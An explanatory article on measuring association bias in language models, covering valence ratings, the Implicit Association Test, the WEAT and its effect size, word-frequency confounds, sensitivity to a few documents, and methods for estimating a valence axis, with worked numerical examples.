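# Measuring Association Bias by Projection onto a Valence Axis, from Word Embeddings to Hidden States

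## Valence, implicit attitudes and word vectors

A language model has association bias when its terms for one group of people tend to lie closer to unpleasant words than its terms for a comparable group do. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, turn text into long lists of numbers, called vectors, and compute with them. Words that people use in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. The vectors therefore roughly record which words occur in similar contexts in the text the model learned from, including what writers tend to mention alongside women, Muslims or the poor. One way to measure these associations is to find a direction among the vectors that runs from unpleasant to pleasant and see where the term for a group falls along it.

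*Evaluating Biased Attitude Associations of Language Models in an Intersectional Context* (Omrani Sabbaghi, Wolfe and Caliskan, 2023) tested whether five language models place "a transgender person" nearer to unpleasant words than "a cisgender person" (someone whose gender matches the sex recorded at birth). It used pairs of long phrases that differed in a single word and ended with "person", and measured how pleasant the vector for "person" was in each phrase. The vector was less pleasant after "transgender" than after "cisgender", with an average effect size (d) of 0.60. An effect size is the difference between two groups' mean scores divided by the standard deviation of all the scores. By convention, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. This result does not establish whether the difference affects what the models do.

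This was the widest of the twelve contrasts Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues measured. It was wider than "smart" against "stupid", which is odd, since "stupid" is an insult and "transgender" is not. Word order may explain part of the gap. Each phrase listed twelve traits in a fixed order, with intelligence fourth and gender eleventh, almost next to "person", and the researchers did not have the computing power to try the other orders. The models are also old and very small by current standards. The largest had 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), so the result tells us little about current systems.

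### Valence

Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant people rate a word or thing to be. For most English speakers, "love" has high valence and "vomit" has low. The psychologist Charles Osgood established the idea's importance in the 1950s. *The Measurement of Meaning* (1957), which he wrote with George Suci and Percy Tannenbaum, describes a technique called the semantic differential. Respondents rate a concept on a series of scales between opposite adjectives, such as beautiful and ugly or brave and cowardly. Many of these ratings rise and fall together, and factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few dimensions behind correlated scores, reduces them to three: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive).

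According to the encyclopedia entry *Semantic differential*, evaluation accounted for most of the variance in the ratings, and Osgood's group connected it with the older notion of an attitude. Later psychologists usually speak of valence, dominance and arousal. Language models show a similar ordering. Wolfe and Caliskan, cited by Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues, found that the models' vectors matched human ratings of valence best and ratings of dominance moderately well, while the correlations for arousal stayed below 0.30. This is a practical reason to start with valence.

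Researchers need human ratings of how pleasant words are to check a model against people. Bellezza, Greenwald and Banaji (1986) published one much-used list in *Words high and low in pleasantness*. They began with 1,545 words that they expected most people to find pleasant or unpleasant, and had groups of 26 to 33 college students rate them from 1 (very unpleasant) to 5 (very pleasant). They kept 129 words with averages above 4.25 and 145 with averages below 2.00, and added 125 nouns from an existing list so that raters would also see words that were neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Another 76 students then rated all 399 words.

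The ratings are very stable. Men's and women's averages correlated at 0.99, although the women used the ends of the scale more. On 155 of the words, the averages correlated at 0.97 with another researcher's ratings of goodness. This shows that American students in the mid-1980s agreed with one another about the words, but other people, or people in other decades, might rate them differently. By design, the list also contains a high proportion of extreme words, so a model can score well against it by separating the very nice words from the very nasty ones, even if it does poorly on those in the middle, where most names for groups of people would fall.

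Bellezza and colleagues also found that pleasantness correlated at 0.46 with familiarity, or how often the students came across a word. A measure that appears to pick up pleasantness could therefore partly be picking up how common a word is. This alone cannot explain the opening example, because "transgender" occurs about twenty times as often as "cisgender" in the books that Google has scanned, and so should have scored as more pleasant. But rare words can also get less reliable vectors, and Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues kept this pair, despite its unequal frequencies, only because they found no better one.

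### The Implicit Association Test

Ratings capture what people are willing to report. Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz (1998), in *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition*, wanted a measure that would depend less on candour, and devised the Implicit Association Test (IAT). It is a sorting task on a computer with two response keys, and it has five steps:

1. The participant sorts first names, pressing one key for names common among Black Americans (Latonya, Ebony) and the other for names common among White Americans (Meredith, Katie).
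2. The participant sorts pleasant words (lucky, gift) from unpleasant ones (poison, grief).
3. Both tasks run together, so that Black names and pleasant words share a key, and White names and unpleasant words share the other.
4. The two sets of names swap keys, and the participant practises the new arrangement.
5. Both tasks run together again, now with White names and pleasant words on one key.

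The score is the difference in average response time between steps 3 and 5. People should respond faster when two categories they already associate share a key than when those categories are on different keys.

The first experiment tried the test on associations that nobody doubted. Thirty-two students sorted about 167 milliseconds faster when flowers shared a key with pleasant words than when insects did, and the advantage for musical instruments over weapons was similar. In the second experiment, Korean American and Japanese American students tended to find it easier to pair pleasant words with surnames from their own group. In the third and most famous experiment, 26 White students were on average 179 milliseconds faster when White names shared a key with pleasant words than when Black names did. On a questionnaire, 19 of them had reported no preference or a preference for Black people,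 but 18 of those 19 showed a White preference on the test.

Greenwald and colleagues took this as a sign of implicit attitudes, which are evaluations that arise automatically and that a person may not recognise or may sincerely reject. They noted that familiarity could also explain the result, since the students probably knew the White names better and people tend to like what they know.

Researchers dispute how well the score predicts an individual's behaviour. Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek (2015) compared two meta-analyses that had estimated average correlations of 0.236 and 0.148. They attributed most of the difference to which findings each had included, and argued that small correlations can still matter across a society. *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior* (Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues, 2018), a larger meta-analysis covering 36,071 people, estimated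 a correlation of about 0.10 for the standard IAT, with effects across the whole field likely to range from −0.14 to 0.32. *On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes* (Axt, Connor and colleagues, 2026), a joint study of 2,114 White Americans by supporters and critics of such tests, found that self-report explained about 45% of the variance in discriminatory behaviour and indirect measures explained about another 2.5%.

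The score also cannot separate warmth towards one group from coldness towards the other, because pairing Black names with pleasant words is the same task as pairing White names with unpleasant ones. A gap of 179 milliseconds could reflect either or both. A variant that shows only one group avoids this. Axt, Buttrick and Feng (2023), in *A comparative investigation of the predictive validity of four indirect measures*, tested more than 100,000 volunteers and found that the one-group version predicted their answers on policy, contact and similar questions better than the standard test did. Any comparison between two groups of words in a model has the same ambiguity, which is one reason to look at where each term falls by itself as well as at the gap between the groups.

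The IAT directly influenced the study of language models. Its 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words came from ratings by Bellezza and colleagues. In 2017 Caliskan and colleagues adapted the test to word vectors as the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which measures similarity between vectors instead of response speed. The pleasant and unpleasant words became seed words, which define the two ends of the scale, and the names became target terms, the words whose association the test measures. Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues used the same seed words 25 years after the students in Washington had sorted them.

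### Words as vectors

Static embeddings, the older kind of word vector, give each word one fixed vector regardless of the sentence it appears in. Algorithms such as GloVe and fastText learn these vectors from which words occur near each other in a very large body of text. If "filth" and "vomit" occur in similar contexts, they get similar vectors, even though the algorithm isn't given their definitions. The drawback is that a word with several senses gets only one vector, so "bank" has the same vector whether it means the side of a river or a business that lends money.

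Language models replaced this with vectors that depend on context. A model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, 24 in GPT-Neo, the largest model in the opening example. Every token has a vector at each layer, called its hidden state, which takes in information from the surrounding tokens from one layer to the next, so it makes sense to ask whether "person" has become more or less pleasant after "transgender". In GPT-Neo, a token takes in information only from the tokens before it, so the test phrases had to end with "person".

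Vectors used in practice contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the same rules apply to a vector of two numbers, which can be drawn as an arrow on paper. The dot product of (a₁, a₂) and (b₁, b₂) is a₁b₁ + a₂b₂. It is positive when the arrows point in broadly the same direction, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when they point in broadly opposite directions. Its magnitude is also proportional to the length of each arrow.

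Two measures are based on the dot product. Cosine similarity divides it by the lengths of both vectors, giving a number between −1 and 1 that depends only on their directions. Projection divides it only by the length of the vector that serves as the axis, giving the other vector's position along that axis. If the axis has length 1, the projection equals the dot product.

Suppose a very small model's valence axis, the direction from unpleasant to pleasant, is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The four word vectors below are invented.

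| Word | Vector | Length | Projection on the axis | Cosine with the axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gift | (3, 4) | 5 | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| carnival | (10, 0) | 10 | 6.0 | 0.60 |
| chair | (4, −3) | 5 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| poison | (−4, −3) | 5 | −4.8 | −0.96 |

For "carnival" the projection is 10 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 6, and dividing by the vector's length of 10 gives a cosine of 0.6. Both measures put "poison" at the unpleasant end and "chair" in the middle, but they put different words at the pleasant end. "Gift" has the highest cosine because it points exactly along the axis. "Carnival" has the largest projection because its vector is twice as long as that of "gift", even though most of that length runs in a direction unrelated to valence. Both rankings are valid, since cosine depends only on direction while projection also depends on length. A study that switches measures can therefore change the order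 of its words without any change in the model.

The WEAT originally used cosine similarity, while Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues used a projection. Their formula divides by the squared length of the axis, whereas the one above divides by the length. This rescales every score by the same factor, which cancels out of the effect size. Either way, each word gets one number that leaves out everything at right angles to the axis, so two terms can share a position on the valence axis and have nothing else in common.

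### What "biased" can mean

Someone who calls a model biased against transgender people may be making any of three claims.

Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues tested the claim that the hidden state for "person" lies lower on the valence axis after "transgender" than after "cisgender". This claim is about the geometry of the vectors, so it can be true or false regardless of what the model writes. A second claim is that the model would express the association, for instance by giving a transgender character in a story a worse temper or a sadder life. The claim that matters most to the people concerned is that the model harms them, for instance when a landlord uses it to screen applications and it rejects transgender applicants whom it would otherwise have accepted.

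These may sometimes be one fact observed at three stages, but an association in the vectors need not affect what a model writes. A model computes its next word from the whole hidden state, of which the position on the valence axis is a small part, and a given task may make no use of that position. Developers also train chatbots not to disparage groups, which could change what a model writes more than it changes the underlying vectors.

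An association also doesn't have to come from hostility. The unpleasant seed words include "assault", "hatred" and "grief", which a sympathetic journalist would need to report violence against transgender people. A model trained on many such reports could place "transgender" close to "hatred" because the reports condemned hatred, and the projection would be the same as if the sources had been abusive. A low score therefore doesn't distinguish between these associations, which suggest different behaviour. A model that learned from sympathetic reports might write with concern about the dangers transgender people face, while one that learned from abuse might write with contempt.

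A model can harm a group without any gap in valence, and an audit of its vectors alone would not detect the harm. For example, a screening model that marks applicants down when the names on their documents do not match would hurt many transgender applicants, even if it placed "transgender" and "cisgender" at the same point on the axis.

In research on the IAT, too, associations proved much easier to demonstrate than their effects on behaviour. The small correlations found in people do not carry over to language models, which differ from people and allow different experiments. A researcher can change a model's hidden state directly, give it the same prompt again and compare the two answers, whereas a psychologist cannot weaken a single association in a person's mind and repeat the test under otherwise identical conditions.

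## The Word Embedding Association Test

In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) asked whether static embeddings contain the associations that people show on the IAT. If they do, flower names should have higher cosines with pleasant words than insect names do. The WEAT compares sets of words because a single word may have several senses but only one vector.

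### Scores, effect size and p-value

The test needs two equal-sized sets of target terms, X and Y (say, flowers and insects), and two sets of seed words, A (pleasant) and B (unpleasant). It has four steps:

1. Give each target term w an association score, its average cosine with the pleasant words minus its average cosine with the unpleasant words: s(w, A, B) = mean cos(w, a) − mean cos(w, b). A positive score means that the term lies closer to the pleasant words.
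2. Add up the scores of the terms in X and subtract the sum of the scores in Y. The result is the test statistic.
3. Pool all the target terms, split them into two equal sets in every possible way, and recompute the statistic for each split. The p-value is the share of splits that separate the terms at least as well as the original grouping does. This is a permutation test.
4. Compute the effect size: d = (mean score in X − mean score in Y) / standard deviation of all the scores.

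In an invented two-dimensional example, the pleasant words are (0.8, 0.6) and (1, 0), and the unpleasant words are (−0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1). All the vectors have length 1, so each cosine is a dot product. The target term (0.96, 0.28) has cosines of 0.936 and 0.96 with the pleasant words, which average 0.948. Its cosines with the unpleasant words are −0.352 and 0.28, which average −0.036. Its association score is the difference between these averages, 0.948 − (−0.036) = 0.984.

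| Set | Target term | Mean cosine, pleasant | Mean cosine, unpleasant | Association score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.948 | −0.036 | 0.984 |
| X | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.780 | 0.540 | 0.240 |
| Y | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.540 | 0.780 | −0.240 |
| Y | (0, 1) | 0.300 | 0.900 | −0.600 |

The scores in X add up to 1.224 and those in Y to −0.84, so the test statistic is 2.064. The mean scores are 0.612 and −0.42, a difference of 1.032. The sample standard deviation of the four scores is about 0.685, which gives d ≈ 1.51. The population standard deviation, which divides by n instead of n − 1, would give d ≈ 1.74. With 50 target terms, the two values of d differ by about 1%.

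There are only six ways to divide the four terms equally between the two sets. The original grouping has the highest statistic, and swapping the two middle terms gives the second highest, 1.104. If ties count, p is therefore 1/6 (about 0.17), the lowest value possible with four terms, however far apart the groups are. Caliskan and colleagues describe the test in words that include ties, but their formula counts only splits that exceed the observed value, which would give an implausible p of 0 here. Longer lists allow lower values. With eight terms in each set, there are 12,870 splits, so p can fall below 0.0001.

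The p-value is the proportion of arbitrary regroupings of the same words that would separate them at least as well as the original grouping. Because the test treats the vectors as fixed, the p-value doesn't measure how the result would change if the vectors were trained on different text.

Dividing every association score in the table by ten reduces the difference between the means from 1.032 to 0.1032, but it also divides the standard deviation by ten, so d stays at 1.51 and the p-value doesn't change. An effect size of 1.51 therefore describes how cleanly the two groups separate, and can occur with associations of any size.

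Caliskan and colleagues also devised a version for a single target term, the Word Embedding Factual Association Test, which divides the term's association score by the standard deviation of its cosines with all the seed words. For the four terms above, it gives 1.58, 0.82, −0.82 and −1.39. The term (0.96, 0.28) scores about four times as high as (0.6, 0.8) on the plain association score but only about twice as high on this one, because the first term's cosines with the seed words vary more. This version suits questions about one word at a time, when the researcher has no natural comparison group.

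### The 2017 results

Caliskan and colleagues ran the tests on pretrained GloVe vectors that other researchers and developers already used, built from 840 billion tokens of web text. They then repeated the tests on vectors from word2vec, another algorithm for static embeddings, built from about 100 billion tokens of Google News. The table gives the results for pleasantness. A positive d means the group named first lies closer to the pleasant words.

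| Contrast | Seed words at each end | d, GloVe | d, word2vec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers vs insects | 25 | 1.50 | 1.54 |
| Musical instruments vs weapons | 25 | 1.53 | 1.63 |
| European American vs African American names, from the IAT | 25 | 1.41 | 0.58 |
| European American vs African American names, from a résumé study | 25 | 1.50 | 1.24 |
| The same résumé names | 8 | 1.28 | 0.72 |
| Young vs old people's names | 8 | 1.21 | −0.08 |

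The flowers and instruments served as a check, since nearly everyone prefers them to insects and weapons. In GloVe, the gap between the two groups of names was almost as wide as the gap between flowers and insects. Because d measures only separation, this doesn't show that the prejudice is as strong as the dislike of insects. Caliskan and colleagues also warned against comparing these values directly with the IAT's effect sizes, which were 1.35 for flowers and insects and 1.17 for names. The IAT's d reflects variation among people, while the WEAT's reflects variation among words.

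The résumé names come from a field experiment by the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan. They answered about 1,300 job advertisements with nearly 5,000 résumés that differed only in the applicant's name, and applicants with European American names were 50% more likely to be offered an interview. The two groups of names also separated clearly in the word vectors. Replacing the IAT's seed words with a shorter list lowered d from 1.50 to 1.28 in GloVe and from 1.24 to 0.72 in word2vec, so the measured effect depends on the choice of seed words.

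The results for flowers and insects and for instruments and weapons barely changed between the two sets of vectors, but those for people's names changed greatly. Caliskan and colleagues said this was because many of the names are rare in Google News, which makes their vectors noisier. Even in the larger corpus, some of the African American names from the IAT were too rare to use, so the researchers dropped them and an equal number of randomly chosen European American names, leaving 32 in each group.

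They used the single-target version to compare vectors with facts about the world. For 50 occupations, they measured how much closer each word was to female terms ("woman", "she", "daughter") than to male ones. These scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in each occupation in the United States in 2015. For 50 first names that both women and men use, the scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the percentage of women among people with that name in the 1990 census. An association in the vectors can therefore accurately reflect who does which job. It could still do harm, for instance if a system scored a male applicant for a nursing job lower because most nurses are women.

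These results are evidence about text. A purely statistical procedure recovered many of the associations that people show on the IAT, so the contexts in which people write these words contain enough information to reproduce those associations. The scores don't identify the contexts. As with "transgender", either hostile remarks or sympathetic reports could lower a name's score. The web pages also don't represent any particular population, so the scores don't describe any identifiable group of people.

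Caliskan and colleagues did not test a hiring system, so their results are much weaker evidence about applications. In an earlier draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) assumed that closeness to pleasant words could stand in for an invitation to interview. They also described how the association might affect a program's output. A crude program that rates film reviews by adding up the valence of every word would give a lower rating to a review that mentioned an actor called Jamal than to the same review with the name Brad. A program trained on rated reviews, however, might learn to give names no weight if they did not help predict the ratings.

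The published paper includes one example of biased output from a real product. Turkish has a single pronoun for "he" and "she", and Google Translate turned two Turkish sentences that used it into "He is a doctor" and "She is a nurse". It did the same with Finnish, Estonian, Hungarian and Persian. But the researchers did not measure the vectors inside the translation system, so the example doesn't show that a higher association score leads to more biased translations.

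### Checking the scores against human ratings

If the association score measures valence, it should correlate with people's ratings of the pleasantness of ordinary words. Toney and Caliskan test this with ValNorm, which computes the single-target score for each rated word, using the IAT's 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words, and correlates the scores with the ratings.

The correlations on the list by Bellezza and colleagues were between 0.82 and 0.88 for seven sets of English vectors from different algorithms and kinds of text. Translated versions of the test gave 0.85 for Chinese and Portuguese, 0.83 for Spanish, 0.80 for German, 0.79 for Polish and 0.73 for Turkish. Vectors from English books of each decade between 1800 and 1990 gave 0.75 to 0.82, even though students rated the words in the 1980s.

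These correlations are high for a method not trained on the ratings, but they probably overstate its accuracy somewhat because the list contains many extreme words. The seed words also come from that list. If they are not removed before testing, each has a cosine of 1 with itself, which pushes its score in the right direction.

ValNorm also doesn't validate the scores of group terms. Agreement with the accepted valence of words like "love" and "vomit" gives a researcher reason to trust the scale for such words, but a first name has no accepted valence to compare its score with. Toney and Caliskan's other results suggest that group associations vary more across languages than those of ordinary words. The variance of d across the seven languages was 0.13 for flowers and insects and 0.09 for instruments and weapons, but 0.45 for the association of men with science and women with the arts. In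 Polish, that association was reversed. Most of the Polish science words were grammatically feminine, and when the researchers removed the direction for grammatical gender from the vectors, the result moved back towards the usual stereotype. Scores can therefore be accurate for most words but still reflect something irrelevant, such as grammatical gender, in the words a researcher is studying.

### Objections to the effect size

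Very small associations can produce a very large d, because d does not depend on their absolute size. *Semantic Properties of Cosine Based Bias Scores for Word Embeddings* (Schröder, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) proves that d always lies between −2 and 2 (using the population standard deviation) and shows that it grows as the scores within each group become more alike. If every name in one group scores 0.31 and every name in the other scores 0.30, the difference is trivial and both groups are on the pleasant side, but d is 2, its maximum. As with the IAT, the gap between two groups does not show whether either of them has an unpleasant association.

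Reporting the association scores themselves would address this problem, but their range depends on the model. Each score is equivalent to a projection onto the line between the average pleasant and unpleasant vectors, so the highest score a term can reach depends on how far apart those averages lie. In the worked example, the maximum is about 1.34. A model that placed the same seed words closer together would have smaller scores throughout, even if its names were arranged in the same way. Schröder and colleagues concluded that the scores of single words are not comparable between models, while d is comparable but can miss bias. A study that reports both lets readers see when a large d reflects a tiny difference in scores.

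Caliskan and colleagues did not base their argument on size. They acknowledged that distances between word vectors have no intuitive meaning, and claimed only that many associations in text have the same direction as those in people. The objection applies more strongly to later uses of the test, such as ranking models from least to most biased or judging whether an attempt to remove bias has worked.

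A d near zero is also hard to interpret. Schröder and colleagues wrote that the WEAT can confirm a bias but "cannot prove the opposite". If two groups of occupations each contain one word that scores 0.5 towards men and one that scores 0.5 towards women, the group averages are equal and d is 0, although every word has a strong gender association. If all the words have the same score, d is undefined because its formula divides by zero. The WEAT's d was designed to measure whether the two groups differ on average, so a researcher who wants to know whether individual words are neutral needs their individual scores.

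A null result can also come from poor vectors. Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, trained GloVe on articles from Simple English Wikipedia, a small encyclopedia in plain language. The d for musical instruments and weapons averaged only 0.11, with a standard deviation of 0.21 between training runs. On 20 years of New York Times articles, with longer vectors, it averaged 1.32. Writers for Simple English Wikipedia surely find instruments more pleasant than weapons, so it is more likely that the smaller model didn't learn the association clearly enough for the test to detect it. A test of two groups of people on those vectors could also miss a real difference, so a null result for people is weak evidence of no difference unless the same vectors pass the test on flowers or instruments.

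### Word frequency

The score depends partly on how common a word is, which is the most damaging objection to using it in studies of group names. Words that are about equally common tend to have vectors close together, and people use positive words more often than negative ones. A rare name can therefore be closer to the unpleasant seed words even if nobody writes anything unpleasant about the people who have it.

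van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, found a striking case of this. They collected 1.12 billion tweets from 214 metropolitan areas in the United States. They first trained a word2vec model on a sample from all the areas together, then continued training a separate copy on 500,000 tweets from each area, and ran the WEAT on every copy with the names and seed words from the 2017 paper. They repeated this five times and averaged the results. A higher score meant that White names lay closer to pleasant words than Black names did.

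The scores initially seemed informative because they correlated at 0.23 with both the average IAT score of each area's residents and how much more warmly residents said they felt towards White people than towards Black people. But areas with higher scores also had less racial resentment (−0.19), less opposition to affirmative action (−0.23) and less residential segregation (−0.19), the opposite of what one would expect from a measure of prejudice. All five associations remained statistically significant after the researchers controlled for poverty, education, population and region.

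They then controlled for one other variable, the share of names in an area's tweets that were distinctively Black. None of the five associations remained significant, and the one with IAT scores fell to 0.06. People tweet Black names more often where more Black people live, so the WEAT had mostly been detecting places where few Black people live. This explains the puzzling signs better than prejudice does.

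The strength of the evidence varies across the five outcomes. The coefficient for segregation was −0.12 with both the ordinary controls and the control for name frequency, so the change in its significance doesn't reflect a smaller association. Name frequency is also closely tied to the racial makeup of an area, which may influence people's attitudes, so controlling for name frequency could remove some real signal along with the distortion. Even so, van Loon and colleagues give good reason to distrust any comparison of WEAT scores between bodies of text in which the names differ in frequency.

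Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, showed that gender bias scores correlate with word frequency even when the text no longer reflects how people write about common and rare things. Using the English Wikipedia, they scored each word by its average cosine with female terms minus its average cosine with male terms, and found that very frequent words tended to score as male. They then randomly shuffled all the words in the encyclopedia, five separate times, and trained new vectors on the shuffled text. Shuffling kept each word's frequency but removed its original context, and with it any genuine association. Frequent words still scored as male with both GloVe and word2vec.

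The likely reason is that "he" appears 11.8 million times in the corpus and "she" only 3.5 million times. Frequent words tend to lie closer to the more frequent set of seed words. Valentini and colleagues did not test pleasant and unpleasant seed words, but expected the same problem wherever the two sets differ in frequency.

In a companion study, *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) changed the frequency of one seed word directly. They randomly deleted sentences containing "he" until the word was rare, while "she" stayed about as common. Random deletion should not change the kinds of context in which "he" appears. With GloVe, however, "war" and "battle" could then score as more female than "hostess", while "lioness" tended to score as male. The experiment gave similar distortions with "African" and "European", and with "rich"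 and "poor". In the shuffled text, frequency and similarity were linked under all 78 combinations of algorithm and settings that they tried, so better settings are unlikely to remove the link.

It is unclear how far this undermines the 2017 result for names. African American names are rarer in the web corpus, so frequency probably contributes to the d of 1.41. If rarity always pushed names towards the unpleasant end, the gap might be wider in Google News, where the names are scarcer, but d fell to 0.58 there. This drop doesn't show that the original result is free of frequency effects, because noisier vectors also spread out the scores within each group, which lowers d. The flower and insect result is less of a concern because the expected answer is known independently.

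Researchers can reduce the problem in several ways. They can choose names of similar frequency, control for frequency statistically as van Loon and colleagues did, or repeat the test on shuffled text to see how much of the gap remains without context. They can also count words directly instead of using vectors. Valentini and colleagues tried a count-based measure, log [P(x | A) / P(x | B)], which compares how likely a word x is to appear near the seed words in A with how likely it is to appear near those in B. It showed no clear dependence on frequency, though its scores were skewed slightly towards male throughout. The measure captures only words that appear close together, so it misses descriptions of a group that use synonyms of the seed words. It is also very noisy for rare words, including many names.

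### Sensitivity to a few documents

Brunet and colleagues asked which documents in a corpus produce a given WEAT score. Deleting one document at a time, retraining the vectors and measuring the change in d would answer this directly, but it would take too much computation for more than a million newspaper articles. They instead approximated how each relevant word vector would move if a document were removed, without retraining. When they deleted selected groups of documents and retrained, the estimates closely matched the actual changes (r² of at least 0.985).

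The average d for the association of men with science and women with the arts was 1.14 in the New York Times corpus. Deleting about 1,000 chosen articles, or 0.07% of the total, reversed its sign. Deleting ten chosen articles from Simple English Wikipedia cut d by 40%. Removing 10,000 articles chosen for their effect on GloVe, less than 1% of the newspaper corpus, also lowered d in word2vec from 1.35 to 0.11.

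The score is still fairly stable unless someone selects documents in order to change it, since deleting documents at random made a significant difference in only 2 of 36 trials. Most of the influential articles were also ones that a measure of how a newspaper writes about women and science ought to respond to. One that lowered the score described the obstacles facing women in astronomy, and one that raised it listed the new members of a scientific academy, nearly all of them men.

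This weakness comes from rare words. Many of the most influential articles were about astronomy or contained "hers", and "astronomy" and "hers" are the rarest words in their lists. A word that appears only a few thousand times gets its vector from few contexts, so a few articles can change that vector substantially, and the WEAT gives the word the same weight as a common one. Someone could therefore make a corpus look unbiased by editing a small number of documents. A researcher could also get a misleading result by accident, particularly with names, if one widely reported crime or scandal dominates the contexts in which a rare name appears.

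The score varies between training runs on the same text because training starts from random numbers. For science and the arts in Simple English Wikipedia, Brunet and colleagues obtained an average d of 0.96 with a standard deviation of 0.15 between runs. Scores from two runs could easily differ by 0.2, and the permutation test does not measure this variation because it uses only one set of vectors. A researcher who compares two corpora therefore needs to train several sets of vectors on each before attributing a gap of that size to the texts.

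## From word lists to a valence axis

The WEAT compares a target term with each seed word in turn, but a single comparison with one fixed direction gives the same score. When every vector has length 1, a cosine is simply a dot product. The average of several dot products with w also equals the dot product of w with the average vector, so:

s(w, A, B) = mean (w · a) − mean (w · b) = w · (mean of A − mean of B)

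The vector in the last bracket runs from the average unpleasant word to the average pleasant word, so it is a valence axis. In the previous section's worked example, the pleasant words average (0.9, 0.3) and the unpleasant words average (−0.3, 0.9), so the axis is (1.2, −0.6). Its dot products with the four target terms equal the earlier association scores.

| Target term | Dot product with (1.2, −0.6) | Projection |
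|---|---|---|
| (0.96, 0.28) | 1.152 − 0.168 = 0.984 | 0.733 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.720 − 0.480 = 0.240 | 0.179 |
| (0.28, 0.96) | 0.336 − 0.576 = −0.240 | −0.179 |
| (0, 1) | 0 − 0.600 = −0.600 | −0.447 |

The projections are these scores divided by the length of the axis, about 1.34, which changes neither the effect size nor the p-value.

The WEAT therefore uses only the two averages of the seed words. A researcher can estimate the direction another way and keep the rest of the test, as Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues did.

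### Four ways to estimate the axis

In the table, p is the vector of a pleasant seed word and n is the vector of an unpleasant one. Two of the methods need the seed words in k matched pairs.

| Method | Axis v |
|---|---|
| Difference of means | mean of all p − mean of all n |
| Averaged antonym pairs | (1/k) Σ (pᵢ − nᵢ) |
| Principal component of paired differences | the vector of length 1 that maximises Σ (v · (pᵢ − nᵢ))² |
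| Linear classifier | the weights in f(x) = v · x + c, fitted so that f is positive for pleasant words and negative for unpleasant ones |

All four give the direction of (1.2, −0.6) in the worked example because its vectors are neatly arranged, but they can give different directions on real vectors.

*SemAxis* (An, Kwak and Ahn, 2018) used the difference of means and scored each word by its cosine with the axis. The paper tested these scores on words that an established dictionary labels positive or negative. With ten seed words at each end, a random positive word scored higher than a random negative one about 92% of the time. The paper then tested 100 axes, each made from one positive and one negative word. The average was 78%. The axis from "good" and "bad" matched the full lists at 92%, but the one from "happy" and "evil" reached only 67%. Adding the ten nearest neighbours of each word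 raised the average to 81% and the worst result to above 71%.

Axes made from the highest- and lowest-rated words in two published lists of ratings scored 78% and 68%, no better than the average single pair. This is surprising, since those words should mark the ends of the scale most clearly. Perhaps very extreme words also bring in topics such as violence, which then become part of the axis.

Choosing antonyms is one way to keep other topics out of the axis. "Rich" and "poor" differ in wealth and little else, so subtracting one word's vector from the other's should cancel most of what they share. Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2018), in *The Geometry of Culture*, averaged such differences to get axes for gender, race and class (which they later called affluence). If the two lists are equally long, averaging the differences gives the same axis as subtracting one list's mean from the other's.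 Matching the words affects which ones a researcher picks, but re-pairing the same words doesn't change the axis.

To check the axes, Kozlowski and colleagues asked 398 Americans to rate 59 items, including foods, sports and first names, on each scale. Across four sets of word vectors, the correlation between ratings and projections was 0.78 to 0.90 for gender, 0.40 to 0.60 for class and 0.17 to 0.70 for race, so a plausible list of antonyms doesn't guarantee a good axis. Among pairs of items that people rated significantly differently, the race axis ordered all the pairs of first names correctly but only 52% of the pairs of clothes, which is close to chance. The clothes differed little in their race ratings, so testing an axis on words with strong associations may not show whether it works for words with weak ones.

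*Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) derived a gender direction from ten word pairs, such as "she" and "he". It used several pairs because single pairs have quirks ("man" is also a verb and an exclamation). Each pair alone correctly sorted between 75% and 93% of 100 words that are male or female by definition. The paper took the difference between the two word vectors in each pair, then used the principal component of the ten differences, the direction along which they vary most, as the gender direction. This direction accounted for most of their variation.

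Schröder and colleagues proved, with a case like the following, that a principal component can miss the intended direction entirely. Suppose one pair has its pleasant word at (1, 2) and its unpleasant word at (−1, −2), and another has them at (1, −2) and (−1, 2). The differences are (2, 4) and (2, −4). Both pleasant words lie to the right of their partners, so the difference of means is (2, 0), a sensible valence axis. But the differences are larger vertically, so the first principal component is (0, 1). The pleasant word is higher on that axis in the first pair and lower in the second, so a word's position on it is unrelated to valence.

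A milder version of this happened in practice when Schröder and colleagues used 25 gender pairs with BERT, an early language model. The first component mostly reflected two pairs that were unlike the other 23. Removing those two gave a component that represented the rest much better. A principal component also has no built-in sign, because v and −v fit equally well, so a researcher has to check which end is pleasant.

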